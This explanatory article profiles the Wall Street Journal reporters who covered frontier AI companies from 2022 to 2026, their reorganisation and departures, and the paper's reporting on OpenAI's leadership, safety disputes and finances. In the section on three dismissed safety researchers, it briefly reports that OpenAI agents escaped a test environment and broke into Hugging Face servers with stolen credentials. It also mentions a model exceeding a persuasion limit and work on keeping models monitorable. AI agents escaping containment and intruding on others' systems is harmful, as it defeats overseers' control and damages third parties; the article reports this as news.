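# The Wall Street Journal's reporters on frontier AI, 2022 to 2026

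## Who covers AI at the Journal, and how the desk changed

The Wall Street Journal is an American daily business and finance newspaper published by Dow Jones, a division of News Corp. At the end of 2024 it had the largest daily print circulation in the United States, about 474,000 copies, according to TheWrap's *Wall Street Journal Cuts Tech Reporters and Editors in Media Reconfiguration*. Since 2022 a small, changing group of its journalists has covered frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

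OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private companies for most of this period. They didn't have to publish quarterly accounts or explain why an executive had left, so outsiders learned a good deal about them from reporters with contacts inside. Nine names recur in the Journal's coverage: the reporters Keach Hagey, Deepa Seetharaman, Berber Jin, Tom Dotan, Meghan Bobrowsky, Asa Fitch and Jeff Horwitz, and the columnists Joanna Stern and Christopher Mims. At least five of the nine had left the Journal by February 2026.

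### Beats and anonymous sources

A beat is a company or subject that a reporter covers continuously. Some of the work is routine, such as covering earnings, product launches, lawsuits and executives' speeches. The more valuable work takes months. The reporter gets to know engineers, investors, lawyers and former staff, mostly without getting anything to print, so that one of them will call when something goes wrong inside the company. Many scoops, or reports that no other outlet has yet published, start with that call. The same contacts help with enterprise reporting, the longer original work that a newsroom starts itself rather than in response to announcements and events.

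The arrangement has drawbacks. A reporter who will need the same sources next month has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and one who covers only one company can miss what is happening across the industry. Contacts also belong to the reporter more than to the paper, so when a beat reporter leaves, the successor may have to build new ones.

Dow Jones' *AI Reporter*, an undated advertisement for a San Francisco job paying $140,000 to $175,000 a year, gives a fair idea of what the Journal's editors want from this beat. Candidates should already have sources inside "the most influential AI labs", among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's DeepMind and xAI. They should be able to develop sources "at all levels of the company", find out what is said in staff meetings and internal memos, and write quick news stories while working on long projects. The new hire will join a mix of beat and enterprise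 reporters.

People inside AI companies rarely talk to a newspaper under their own names. Many have signed confidentiality agreements, and they can lose their jobs and valuable shares for leaking. So the paper relies on anonymous sources, whose identities the reporter knows but the paper withholds. The usual description, "people familiar with the matter", could mean a board member, an investor who saw a slide deck, a former employee with a grievance or a lawyer on the other side of a deal. Reporters try to compensate by finding a second source or a document, and by asking the company about the claim before publication. Readers still cannot weigh the source's motive, so they have to judge the claim by the reporter's record, the company's reply and whatever comes out later.

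On October 1, 2026, the Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), a reconstruction of the coverage by the small blog Bot Mutiny, traces the sourcing for each part of the story. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to the Journal, on the record, that the company had parted ways with three people for violating its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". The Journal added the researchers' names in an update and attributed them to anonymous sources. OpenAI did not say what the information was or who had received it, and Bot Mutiny found no statement from the researchers. TechCrunch, Quartz, Fox Business and Decrypt also carried the news, but all four worked from the Journal's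 report and so did not independently confirm it.

### The nine journalists

The Journal's AI coverage grew out of older beats. Jin joined from The Information, a subscription news site about the technology industry, on June 13, 2022, to cover startups and venture capital. *WSJ hires Jin to cover VC and startups* (Roush, 2022) announced the move on Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism that is the most convenient running record of who has joined and left. OpenAI was then one startup among many. After ChatGPT came out that November, the startup beat included one of the biggest business stories in the world. Jin later reported that OpenAI had missed targets.

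The Journal hired Dotan in January 2023 to cover Microsoft and business technology, according to *WSJ hires Dotan to cover Microsoft and business tech* (Roush, 2023). Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI the same month. Fitch covered the chipmakers, including Nvidia, whose processors the AI companies were buying as fast as they could.

Three of the nine reporters came to AI through covering Facebook, now Meta. Seetharaman joined from Reuters in 2015 and covered Facebook, then politics and technology, then AI. *WSJ tech reporter Seetharaman departing* (Roush, 2025) lists a George Polk Award and a Gerald Loeb Award among her prizes. Horwitz came from the Associated Press in early 2019 to cover Facebook, according to *WSJ hires AP reporter Horwitz to cover Facebook* (Roush, 2019). Bobrowsky, a technology reporter for the Journal in California since 2021, took over the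 Meta beat in December 2024, according to *WSJ taps Bobrowsky to cover Meta* (Roush, 2024).

Unlike the others, Hagey is a media reporter by background. According to a March 2026 version of the Wikipedia article *Keach Hagey*, she covers the dealings between technology companies and the media, and she has also covered OpenAI. She wrote a biography of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

| Journalist | Subject at the Journal | Dates at the paper | Latest known position |
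|---|---|---|---|
| Berber Jin | Startups and venture capital, OpenAI | From June 2022 | Unconfirmed for late 2026 |
| Tom Dotan | Microsoft, business technology | January 2023 to March 2025 | Lost his job in the March 2025 cuts |
| Asa Fitch | Chip companies | To March 2025 | Lost his job in the March 2025 cuts |
| Deepa Seetharaman | Facebook, then politics and technology, then AI | 2015 to spring 2025 | Left the Journal |
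| Jeff Horwitz | Facebook, later Meta | Early 2019 to mid-2025 | Joined Reuters in June 2025 |
| Meghan Bobrowsky | Technology; Meta from December 2024 | From 2021 | Unconfirmed for late 2026 |
| Keach Hagey | Media and technology, OpenAI | To at least March 2026 | Unconfirmed for late 2026 |
| Joanna Stern | Personal technology column and video | December 2013 to February 2026 | Runs her own venture; outside contributor |
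| Christopher Mims | Technology column | From 2014 | Unconfirmed for late 2026 |

AI stories also come from neighbouring beats. Robert McMillan, for example, reported on computer security for the paper in 2026.

### Two columns

Unlike the other seven, Stern and Mims were columnists, who explain or argue in a regular column and mostly work without confidential sources.

In March 2024 Stern interviewed Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, on camera and asked what data OpenAI had used to train Sora, its model that generates video from a written description. Murati said the company had used publicly available and licensed data, but she was not sure whether that included YouTube videos. One would expect a chief technology officer to know, and the answer mattered because copyright owners were already suing AI companies over their training data. The next month YouTube's chief executive,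 Neal Mohan, told Bloomberg that training on the site's videos would break its terms of use. The interview put on the record that a senior OpenAI executive would not or could not say whether Sora's training data included YouTube videos. Viewers could also judge her answer for themselves, which they cannot do when a source is anonymous.

In a sceptical column of May 2024, *The AI Revolution Is Already Losing Steam*, Mims argued that improvement in the models was slowing, partly because developers had already used most of the text on the internet. He also argued that the systems were expensive to run and had fewer uses than their makers had hoped. His forecast about capability was wrong. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, which opened a way to get better results without finding vast amounts of new text. Progress since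 then has been rapid. Mims was closer to right about expense, since building and running these systems still takes enormous sums.

### The reorganisation of March 4, 2025

Two senior editors made an unannounced visit to the Journal's San Francisco bureau on the morning of Tuesday, March 4, 2025, Darcy (2025) reported in *The WSJ’s Tech Sell-Off*, an article for his media newsletter, Status. Marie Beaudette, who oversaw business, finance and economic coverage, had flown in with Charles Forelle, the deputy editor in chief. Staff heard that the paper had dismissed Jason Dean, the global technology editor, and more bad news came while they were still saying goodbye to him.

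The editor in chief, Emma Tucker, explained the changes in a memo that day, which Talking Biz News published. She wrote that "the time has come" to organise the coverage around technology's "all-encompassing role in the economy and our lives". Technology coverage would become part of a Technology & Media group based in New York. Sarah Krouse, until then the Los Angeles bureau chief, would run it, overseeing the technology staff in San Francisco and New York, the media reporters in New York and the entertainment team in Los Angeles. The memo also announced plans for two deputy bureau chiefs for technology, one on each coast, an enterprise team with two new jobs in San Francisco, and a technology writer in New York for Heard on the Street, the paper's investment commentary column (Roush, 2025, *WSJ cuts tech staff, creates tech and media team*). Beats would change over the following weeks so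 that more of them had "a wide ambit" and fewer focused narrowly on single companies, and the memo's last paragraph covered the job losses.

The next day Roush (2025), in *Here are the WSJ tech journalists whose jobs were eliminated*, published the names. The six reporters were:

- Asa Fitch, who covered Intel, Nvidia, Qualcomm and other chip companies
- Tom Dotan, who covered Microsoft, Salesforce and other sellers of business technology
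- Miles Kruppa, who covered Google and its parent, Alphabet
- Aaron Tilley, who covered Apple
- Alexa Corse, who covered social media and AI
- Sarah Needleman, who covered video games and social media and had been at the paper since 2001

Besides Dean, who had worked at the Journal for 24 years, the paper cut four editors: Liz Wollman, Tom Gryta, Eric Bellman and Ben Fritz. Gryta's subjects included semiconductors, and Fritz, the AI editor, supervised coverage of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Two more reporters, whom Roush did not name, could take a buyout. That may be why Darcy's later count, Dean plus "about a dozen others", is slightly higher than the list of eleven.

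For AI coverage, which journalists the paper cut matters more than how many. In one day it lost its reporters on the leading AI chipmaker, on OpenAI's largest corporate backer and on Google, along with the editor who coordinated their stories. It kept Hagey, Jin and Seetharaman, the reporters closest to OpenAI, so the reorganisation did not at first affect the contacts behind its OpenAI scoops.

It is unclear whether the reason Tucker gave for the cuts was the real one. In her memo, she did not mention saving money or the quality of anyone's work. Her case is reasonable, because AI was affecting chips, cloud computing, media and labour, and a reporter who covers only Microsoft is badly placed to follow it. But a newspaper can widen a beat without dismissing the reporter who covers it, and dismissing that reporter loses the contacts a business newspaper has paid them for years to build. Darcy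 wrote that the cuts raised questions about the rationale. TheWrap reported the cuts alongside layoffs that winter at Disney, Forbes, Vox and The Washington Post. Those layoffs make a financial motive plausible but do not show that there was one.

### Company beats return

Two months later, in May, Darcy (2025) reported in *Emma's Beat Retreat*, citing several people familiar with the matter, that the newsroom was quietly bringing back company beats and that morale on the technology team had hit a low. He slightly overstated the original plan when he wrote that company beats had seemed to be "out", since Tucker had promised only fewer of them, but later staff notices support his report that the beats were returning. By 2026 the paper had a reporter focusing on each of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and that August it hired a new one for Google.

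People kept leaving in the meantime. Seetharaman's departure became public on April 30, 2025, eight weeks after the cuts. Horwitz, who had investigated Meta's chatbots that spring, went to Reuters in June as a tech investigations reporter, a role that *Reuters hires WSJ's Horwitz* (Roush, 2025) described as new. He continued to cover Meta there, and the Pulitzer Prizes honoured him and Engen Tham for reporting on the company's willingness to expose users, including children, "to scams and AI manipulation" (*Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*).

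Stern published her last column as a full-time employee on February 6, 2026, after more than 500 columns and 400 videos. She said in her farewell note (in Roush, 2026, *WSJ personal tech columnist Stern is departing*) that she was leaving to build a media company about consumer technology and would keep contributing to the Journal. Sebastian Herrera, who covered Microsoft, AI and cloud computing, had left by the end of April (Roush, 2026, *Tech reporter Herrera departs WSJ*). Katherine Blunt, who covered Google and how AI is changing search, left for Brunswick Group, a corporate communications adviser, as Roush reported in June (2026, *Blunt departs WSJ for Brunswick Group*).

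The Journal also hired reporters from other outlets. Kate Clark came from Bloomberg in December 2025 to cover venture capital and startups, the subject Jin had started on (Roush, 2025, *WSJ hires Bloomberg’s Clark to cover startups and venture capital*). Anissa Gardizy took up a new post on cloud computing and AI infrastructure in July 2026, after three years covering cloud providers for The Information (Roush, 2026, *WSJ hires The Information’s Gardizy*). Erin Woo, hired in August to cover Google, also came from The Information, where her main beat had been OpenAI (Roush, 2026, *WSJ hires Woo to cover Google*).

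Counting Jin, the Journal has now hired three people directly from The Information, a specialist site where Clark and Dotan had also worked earlier in their careers. The Information, in turn, rehired Tilley, one of the six reporters cut in March 2025, to cover Apple. Hiring from a rival that depends on scoops about the same companies is the quickest way to replace lost contacts, and it fits the advertisement's demand for people who arrive with sources. The match is not exact, because Woo's best contacts were presumably at OpenAI and she now covers Google.

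Of the original nine, only Hagey, Jin, Bobrowsky and Mims have no reported departure. Darcy did not mention them when naming people who had recently left in July 2026, which is weak evidence that they were still at the Journal that summer. Their positions at the end of 2026 are unconfirmed.

### Corrections in 2026

*The WSJ's Tech Tremors* (Darcy, 2026) reports that in late spring 2026 the Journal's technology reporters began talking about an unusually high number of corrections coming out of San Francisco, which they understood to be worrying senior editors. Darcy's newsletter reviewed several months of these corrections, which were to stories about Apple, Amazon, Google, Palantir, Oracle and other large technology companies. Many fixed minor factual errors, and several fixed wrong figures, such as millions instead of billions. Even a small correction goes on the reporter's record at the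 Journal and appears on a public page of the day's corrections.

Darcy's sources, unnamed people familiar with the matter, blamed the errors largely on "new organizational workflow issues" after the firings. *Behind the tech coverage overhaul at the WSJ* (Roush, 2026) quoted the passage the next day. Some of the sources called the mood on the desk mixed, and others called it terrible. Their explanation for the errors is believable, since the paper had removed five editors, and editors catch mistakes such as a misplaced "million". But staff who resented the layoffs would also be inclined to blame the reorganisation, and the timing alone cannot settle the cause. Reporters had been leaving and arriving all year, and new people on unfamiliar beats make mistakes under any workflow.

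Darcy's list of companies does not include OpenAI, and his review does not show errors in the Journal's OpenAI scoops. Errors in those stories can be harder to catch, however. A figure that is off by a factor of a thousand is easy to spot and correct because the right one is usually in a public filing. When a story relies on several unnamed people's accounts of a private company, an error can stand for months before any outsider can notice it.

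## How the Journal reported on OpenAI's leadership and safety

The Journal's biggest OpenAI story was the dismissal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023. The paper covered the events as they happened, and in March 2025 it published a much fuller account by Keach Hagey. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had by then sued the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and the case produced sworn testimony about the same events. Outsiders can therefore check parts of the Journal's story against that testimony, which is seldom possible with anonymous accounts of a private company.

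### From a profile to a biography

Berber Jin and Hagey published "The Contradictions of Sam Altman, AI Crusader" on March 31, 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out. Altman had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, partly to keep people from building powerful AI according to what was most profitable. By 2023 he was running a company that had billions of dollars from Microsoft and was competing commercially with Google, though he held no direct stake in it.

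After the profile, Hagey wrote *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman published on May 20, 2025. She interviewed more than 250 people, including Altman's relatives, teachers, investors and colleagues, and spent hours with Altman. Shortly before publication, Altman wrote on X that he and OpenAI had taken part in only two of the forthcoming books about them, Hagey's and one by Ashlee Vance.

That cooperation shaped how reviewers read the book. The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* reviewed it with another book on OpenAI published the same day, called both excellent, and described Hagey's as "what could be called the authorised version". The label describes her access to Altman better than it describes her findings. A subject who gives a biographer hours of his time gets many chances to explain himself, which is a reason to read the book with some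 caution. But the chapter on Altman's dismissal relies heavily on people who wanted him removed, and it did him more damage than anything the Journal had printed in 2023.

### The first explanations

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board, texted Altman on the evening of November 16, 2023, asking to talk at noon the next day. When Altman joined the video call, the whole board was there except Greg Brockman, his closest ally. Sutskever told Altman he was fired. The board's public statement said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no example. Microsoft learned of the firing one minute before everyone else, according to *Sam Altman* (2026), a long profile on a personal website. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave, and within five days Altman had his job back.

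The Journal's technology reporters had no warning either. In the last episode of *Artificial* (2024), the paper's podcast series about OpenAI, they recalled where they were when they heard. One was on the way to buy a sandwich, another was in the woods with a Girl Scout troop, and a third got the news in a text from a parent.

The board would not explain its decision, so reporters had to find the reasons elsewhere. The Journal's first major explanation was ideological. That month it published "How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley—and Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI", about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Two of the directors who voted against Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the movement.

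In December the coverage moved toward Altman's conduct. Toner told Meghan Bobrowsky and Deepa Seetharaman that the board had wanted to strengthen OpenAI and help it carry out its mission, but she would not go into detail. On Christmas Eve the paper reported that senior employees at Altman's first company, Loopt, had twice urged its directors to remove him. By the end of the year, the Journal had reported that the board and earlier colleagues distrusted Altman, but it had described few specific incidents at OpenAI.

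### What the 2025 extract added

The Journal ran an extract from the book in late March 2025 as "The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI", in which Hagey described the incidents. Al-Sibai wrote in the Futurism article *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey drew on dozens of interviews with insiders. Zvi Mowshowitz went through her claims one by one in *OpenAI #12*, a post on his AI newsletter.

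OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve new models and features before release. Hagey reported that Altman told OpenAI's directors the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner found it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 on users in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman had not told the directors. Later, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department considered a review of GPT-4 Turbo unnecessary. OpenAI's top lawyer denied saying so. Mowshowitz thought that skipping the review might have been reasonable, and that misreporting the lawyer's opinion was the serious offence.

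Another claim was that the directors had learned that Altman personally owned OpenAI's startup fund, which invested in other companies. He said this was a temporary arrangement made for tax reasons.

The newest part of the account was about the sources of the board's evidence. Murati complained to the directors about years of dysfunction under Altman. Brockman nominally reported to her but went directly to Altman whenever they disagreed. When she raised such problems with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she promised not to take her criticism to the board. Sutskever's grievance was that Altman had promised control of the company's research to both him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, which led to months of lost work.

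Sutskever collected dozens of examples of alleged lies and other bad behaviour by Altman, many with screenshots from Murati's Slack, the company's internal chat program. He sent them to Toner as PDFs in self-destructing emails, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025). He had also caught Altman in what Hagey considered the worst lie. Altman told him that McCauley wanted Toner off the board over an article Toner had written, but McCauley had not said that.

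This largely explains the board's silence in 2023. The directors were protecting Murati, whose screenshots they had relied on. They even made her interim chief executive without telling her why they had fired Altman, and she soon joined the staff in demanding his return. Mowshowitz guessed that Murati was also a source for Hagey, but stressed that he had no inside knowledge. If he was right, one of the main witnesses helped shape the first detailed account of the events, and readers could not take her involvement into account.

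Mowshowitz praised the reporting but objected to the opening. Hagey began with a dinner at which the investor Peter Thiel warned Altman that "the safety people" would destroy OpenAI, and Mowshowitz worried that anyone who stopped reading early would accept the explanation that the rest of the extract refutes. The complaint is fair, and it applies at least as well to the Journal's effective altruism story of November 2023. Mowshowitz was not neutral, though, because he had argued since that November that Altman deserved to be fired, and he welcomed the extract as proof that he had been right.

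### The account compared with later evidence

Sutskever's deposition in Musk's case on October 1, 2025, confirmed what Hagey's anonymous sources had said about the documents and their origin. He testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, that he had sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He began the memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

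The same testimony made the memo look less reliable. Sutskever had believed what Murati told him and had not checked it with the other people involved. One passage concerned Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. Murati had heard that story from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Sutskever testified that he had since learned how much firsthand knowledge matters. The deposition establishes what the directors read before they voted, but the accounts of many incidents had passed through two or three people before they reached the memo.

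Other claims can be checked outside the lawsuit:

- **The startup fund.** A securities filing in spring 2024 showed that Altman had given up control of it. OpenAI said the original structure was meant to be temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. Nobody disputes that he owned it. The argument is over whether he should have told the directors, and Toner has said publicly that he did not.
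- **The test in India.** Microsoft at first denied to The New York Times, in June 2024, that it had used GPT-4 there. It then conceded that a small test had included an early version of the model and that the joint safety board had not reviewed it beforehand.
- **The three enhancements, the lawyer's opinion and the remark about McCauley.** These depend much more on the word of people who took part in the dispute.

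Toner had told part of the story under her own name ten months before the extract appeared. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported on a podcast interview in which she said the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. The New Yorker also covered the safety approvals and the India test in April 2026, according to the online summary *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*. Its account adds some support to the Journal's, but less than it seems to, because only a handful of people were in a position to know and both publications probably spoke to some of the same ones.

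After The New York Times wrote about Murati's role in March 2024, her lawyer said it was "flat wrong" that she had gone to the board to get Altman fired. That is compatible with Hagey's version, in which Murati supplied complaints and screenshots and others concluded that he should be fired.

OpenAI has mainly replied by pointing to an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which the company commissioned after Altman's return. In March 2024 the company announced that the investigation had found that the old board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or finances, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The finding about the board's motives fits Hagey's reporting quite well, but the one about Altman's conduct is hard for an outsider to assess because the lawyers wrote no report and briefed two directors orally. Six people close to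 the inquiry alleged to The New Yorker that its design limited transparency.

Altman told the court at the trial, which opened in April 2026, that he was an "honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to an Associated Press story that Fortune carried on May 12. He was under oath, and his testimony denied the board's general charge. Sutskever's deposition, also sworn, is evidence that the charge was made.

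### Seetharaman's stories on safety

Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety staff had left by August 2024, and that Murati often had to settle arguments between cautious researchers and the commercial team. Seetharaman, who moved to Reuters in 2025, wrote two stories that showed what those arguments were about.

The first, with Matt Barnum in August 2024, revealed that OpenAI had an unreleased tool for detecting text written by ChatGPT. A language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, from several likely candidates. The tool slightly changed those choices to create a pattern that a reader would not notice but a detector could find, given enough text. According to internal documents, the tool was 99.9% accurate. The company had argued about it for two years. In one survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI marked its text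 and a rival did not.

OpenAI told the Journal that the method was promising but that people could get around it, and that it might disproportionately affect groups such as non-native English speakers. It then updated an existing blog post to say that it had built such a method. The post said the watermark survived light paraphrasing but that a user could remove it by having another model reword the text. This confirmed nearly all of the Journal's story, leaving only OpenAI's motives in dispute. The survey suggests that commercial worries played a part alongside technical ones. The story came out less than three months after News Corp, the Journal's owner, signed a content contract with OpenAI, but it shows no sign of having been softened.

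Seetharaman's second story, in September 2024, was about GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched that May, a day before a big Google event. Citing unnamed sources, she reported that the safety team had nine days for its tests and worked 20-hour days. She wrote that a further analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion, the ability to talk people into changing their beliefs or doing something dangerous.

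The claim that OpenAI rushed the tests is well supported. The Washington Post had reported in July that OpenAI squeezed them into about a week. The company replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but admitted that the launch had been stressful. The persuasion finding is less certain. In August OpenAI published a safety report that rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as "medium", a level at which its rules allowed release. Both accounts could be true if an early analysis gave a higher score and later work lowered it, but OpenAI has not published the early analysis.

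### The three dismissed researchers

On October 1, 2026, the Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Scrutiny of the company's safety work had increased greatly by then. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Two days before the Journal's story, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had disregarded employees' warnings, as Bot Mutiny noted.

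An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the dismissals the same day in a statement to CBS News for *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), so they can be established without the Journal's reporting. The Journal got the researchers' names from anonymous sources, and the names were correct. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang published a joint letter a week later, and OpenAI used their first names in its response. Later coverage credits the Journal with the scoop without naming a reporter.

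The most serious claim in the Journal's report was that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe three rather different cases.

Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that Forlini (2026) quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for such an investigation while this one was under way.

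Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree on limits that would keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning and catch it misbehaving. This work required a lot of contact with outsiders. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

Wang's case involved no outside organisation. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and by her account the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.

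If these accounts are accurate, the Journal's description fits Korbak, may fit Balesni and does not fit Wang. Its sources may have combined separate allegations, or they may have known of accusations against Wang that she left out of her account. OpenAI's statements don't help resolve this. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it did not connect the firings to METR or Hugging Face.

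The three also wrote in the letter that they "did not share the news of our firings with the media". If so, someone else gave the Journal the names, quite possibly people still at OpenAI, who may have had their own reasons for presenting the case as a leak. The researchers also denied a rumour that they were the source for The Information's September article about a less monitorable design behind OpenAI's Astra model. They said that article had undermined their own work.

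Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes OpenAI's October 9 reply that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The two statements conflict less than they appear to, because a company can sincerely believe it is enforcing a confidentiality rule and still frighten the people whose job is to talk to outside investigators.

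Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR or to restrict what auditors could see. They asked the company to keep Altman's public promise of September 12 to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They also asked it to state clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations.

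## How the Journal reported on OpenAI's finances

Berber Jin's original beat was startups and venture capital, which is mostly about who is investing in which young company and at what price. Investors know this, and they also see a company's revenue, forecasts and costs. As OpenAI grew, such contacts became useful for much more than news of its next funding round.

### From share sales to computing contracts

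On January 5, 2023, five weeks after ChatGPT came out, Jin and Miles Kruppa reported that OpenAI was discussing a share sale that would value it at about $29 billion. This was a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from existing holders such as employees, so the company gets no money. The valuation was roughly double that of a similar sale in 2021. In April TechCrunch reported that the sale had gone ahead at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion. The Journal's figure held up well for a story about unfinished negotiations, in which either side may leak a hopeful number.

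On February 8, 2024, Keach Hagey and Asa Fitch, then the paper's chip reporter, wrote that Sam Altman was seeking investors for a project to expand the world's capacity to make AI chips. He had talked to the government of the United Arab Emirates, among others, and the project might need $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Worldwide chip sales in 2023 were about $527 billion. The range came from one unnamed person, but the Journal stated without qualification in the headline that Altman was seeking trillions.

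OpenAI confirmed that it was discussing chips, energy and data centres, but did not confirm the sum. Altman joked on X that he might as well make it $8 trillion. On Lex Fridman's podcast that March, he denied ever having said that he was raising $7 trillion and implied that the figure was misinformation. His denial does not rule out that he had mentioned such a sum as an estimate of what many companies and governments together might spend over the years.

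No fund of that size appeared, but the Journal was right about the scale of his ambitions. OpenAI later planned to spend $1.4 trillion on computing, then cut the figure to about $600 billion through 2030, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*.

About half of that $600 billion was for Oracle, which sells cloud computing. The Journal reported on September 10, 2025, that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years. The day before, Oracle had announced a huge rise in contracted future revenue without saying how much of it came from OpenAI. Within two weeks, OpenAI confirmed that the deal was worth more than $300 billion over five years.

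The Oracle contract also changed what reporters covering OpenAI's finances had to follow. It committed OpenAI to spending an average of $60 billion a year, more than four times its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. A valuation, by contrast, is an opinion about what a company is worth and doesn't oblige anyone to pay that amount.

### The report of April 27, 2026

Jin asked whether OpenAI could afford such commitments in *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO* (2026), which the Journal published on April 27. An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Low (2026) reproduced most of the article in a blog post, *OpenAI Is Missing Key Revenue, User Targets Affecting Plans For IPO*.

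Jin reported that OpenAI had missed its internal goal of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. It had also missed ChatGPT's revenue target for the year, after Google's rival chatbot Gemini grew quickly, and was struggling with subscriber cancellations. Early in 2026 it missed several monthly revenue targets as it lost ground to Anthropic in coding and in sales to businesses.

The other half of the story covered an argument inside the company. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had told other leaders she was worried that OpenAI might not be able to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough. Directors were examining the data-centre deals more closely and questioning Altman's efforts to get even more capacity. Altman also wanted to move faster towards going public than Friar, who doubted that OpenAI should do so by the end of 2026 because its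 internal controls were not yet good enough for a public company's reporting duties.

Jin attributed nearly all of this to unnamed people described as familiar with "the matter", "the goals" or OpenAI's "finances". Readers can't tell whether these were several people with different jobs or the same few. The one internal document that Jin cited was a memo to investors that favored OpenAI, arguing that the company had secured more computing capacity than Anthropic and that Anthropic's caution had been a mistake.

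### Missing a target while growing

OpenAI was growing fast when it missed these targets. In late February 2026, it announced that ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). That was 125% more than a year earlier, by The Next Web's figures.

OpenAI's annualised revenue, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, also rose from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion two months later, according to The Standard's *OpenAI tops US$25 billion in annualized revenue*, which relied on reporting by The Information. The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter* puts revenue for that quarter at nearly half the total for 2025. So OpenAI's managers had planned for even faster growth than they got. Jin did not claim that the business was shrinking,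 although a reader who saw only the headline might have thought so.

A miss of this kind matters more at OpenAI than at most companies because OpenAI had signed contracts on the assumption that its forecasts would come true. Its finances left little room for a shortfall, which explains Friar's reported worry. The Next Web gives OpenAI's 2030 revenue target as $280 billion, up from about $25 billion. Reaching it in four years would require growth of about 83% a year. At 60% a year, which would still be extraordinary for a company of this size, OpenAI would fall about $116 billion short in 2030 alone. It had just raised $122 billion, but Jin reported that some of the money was conditional and that OpenAI expected to burn through that much in three years even if it met its revenue targets.

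Jin's story did not give the size of the revenue misses. Gene Munster, an analyst whose firm owns a stake in OpenAI, raised this with Fortune (Roytburg, 2026, *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*). He thought the story was true but that people were reading too much into it, and he said it was unclear whether OpenAI had missed its ordinary projections or more ambitious "stretch" targets. His objection is a good one despite his financial interest, because Jin's wording would fit both a 2% miss on a stretch target and a 20% miss on the basic plan, which would have very different implications for the computing contracts.

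### OpenAI's reply and the critics

Altman and Friar issued a joint statement on the night of publication, calling any suggestion of a division between them "ridiculous" and saying they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". The next day OpenAI told Bloomberg that the report was "prime clickbait" and that the company was "firing on all cylinders", according to SiliconANGLE's *Chip stocks drop on report OpenAI missed ChatGPT growth targets* (2026).

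None of these replies denied that OpenAI had missed a target. They were about the company's mood, its momentum and the relationship between two executives. Even their account of that relationship conflicts less with Jin's than it seems to, since a finance chief can want all the computing power the company can afford and still doubt that it can afford what it has ordered.

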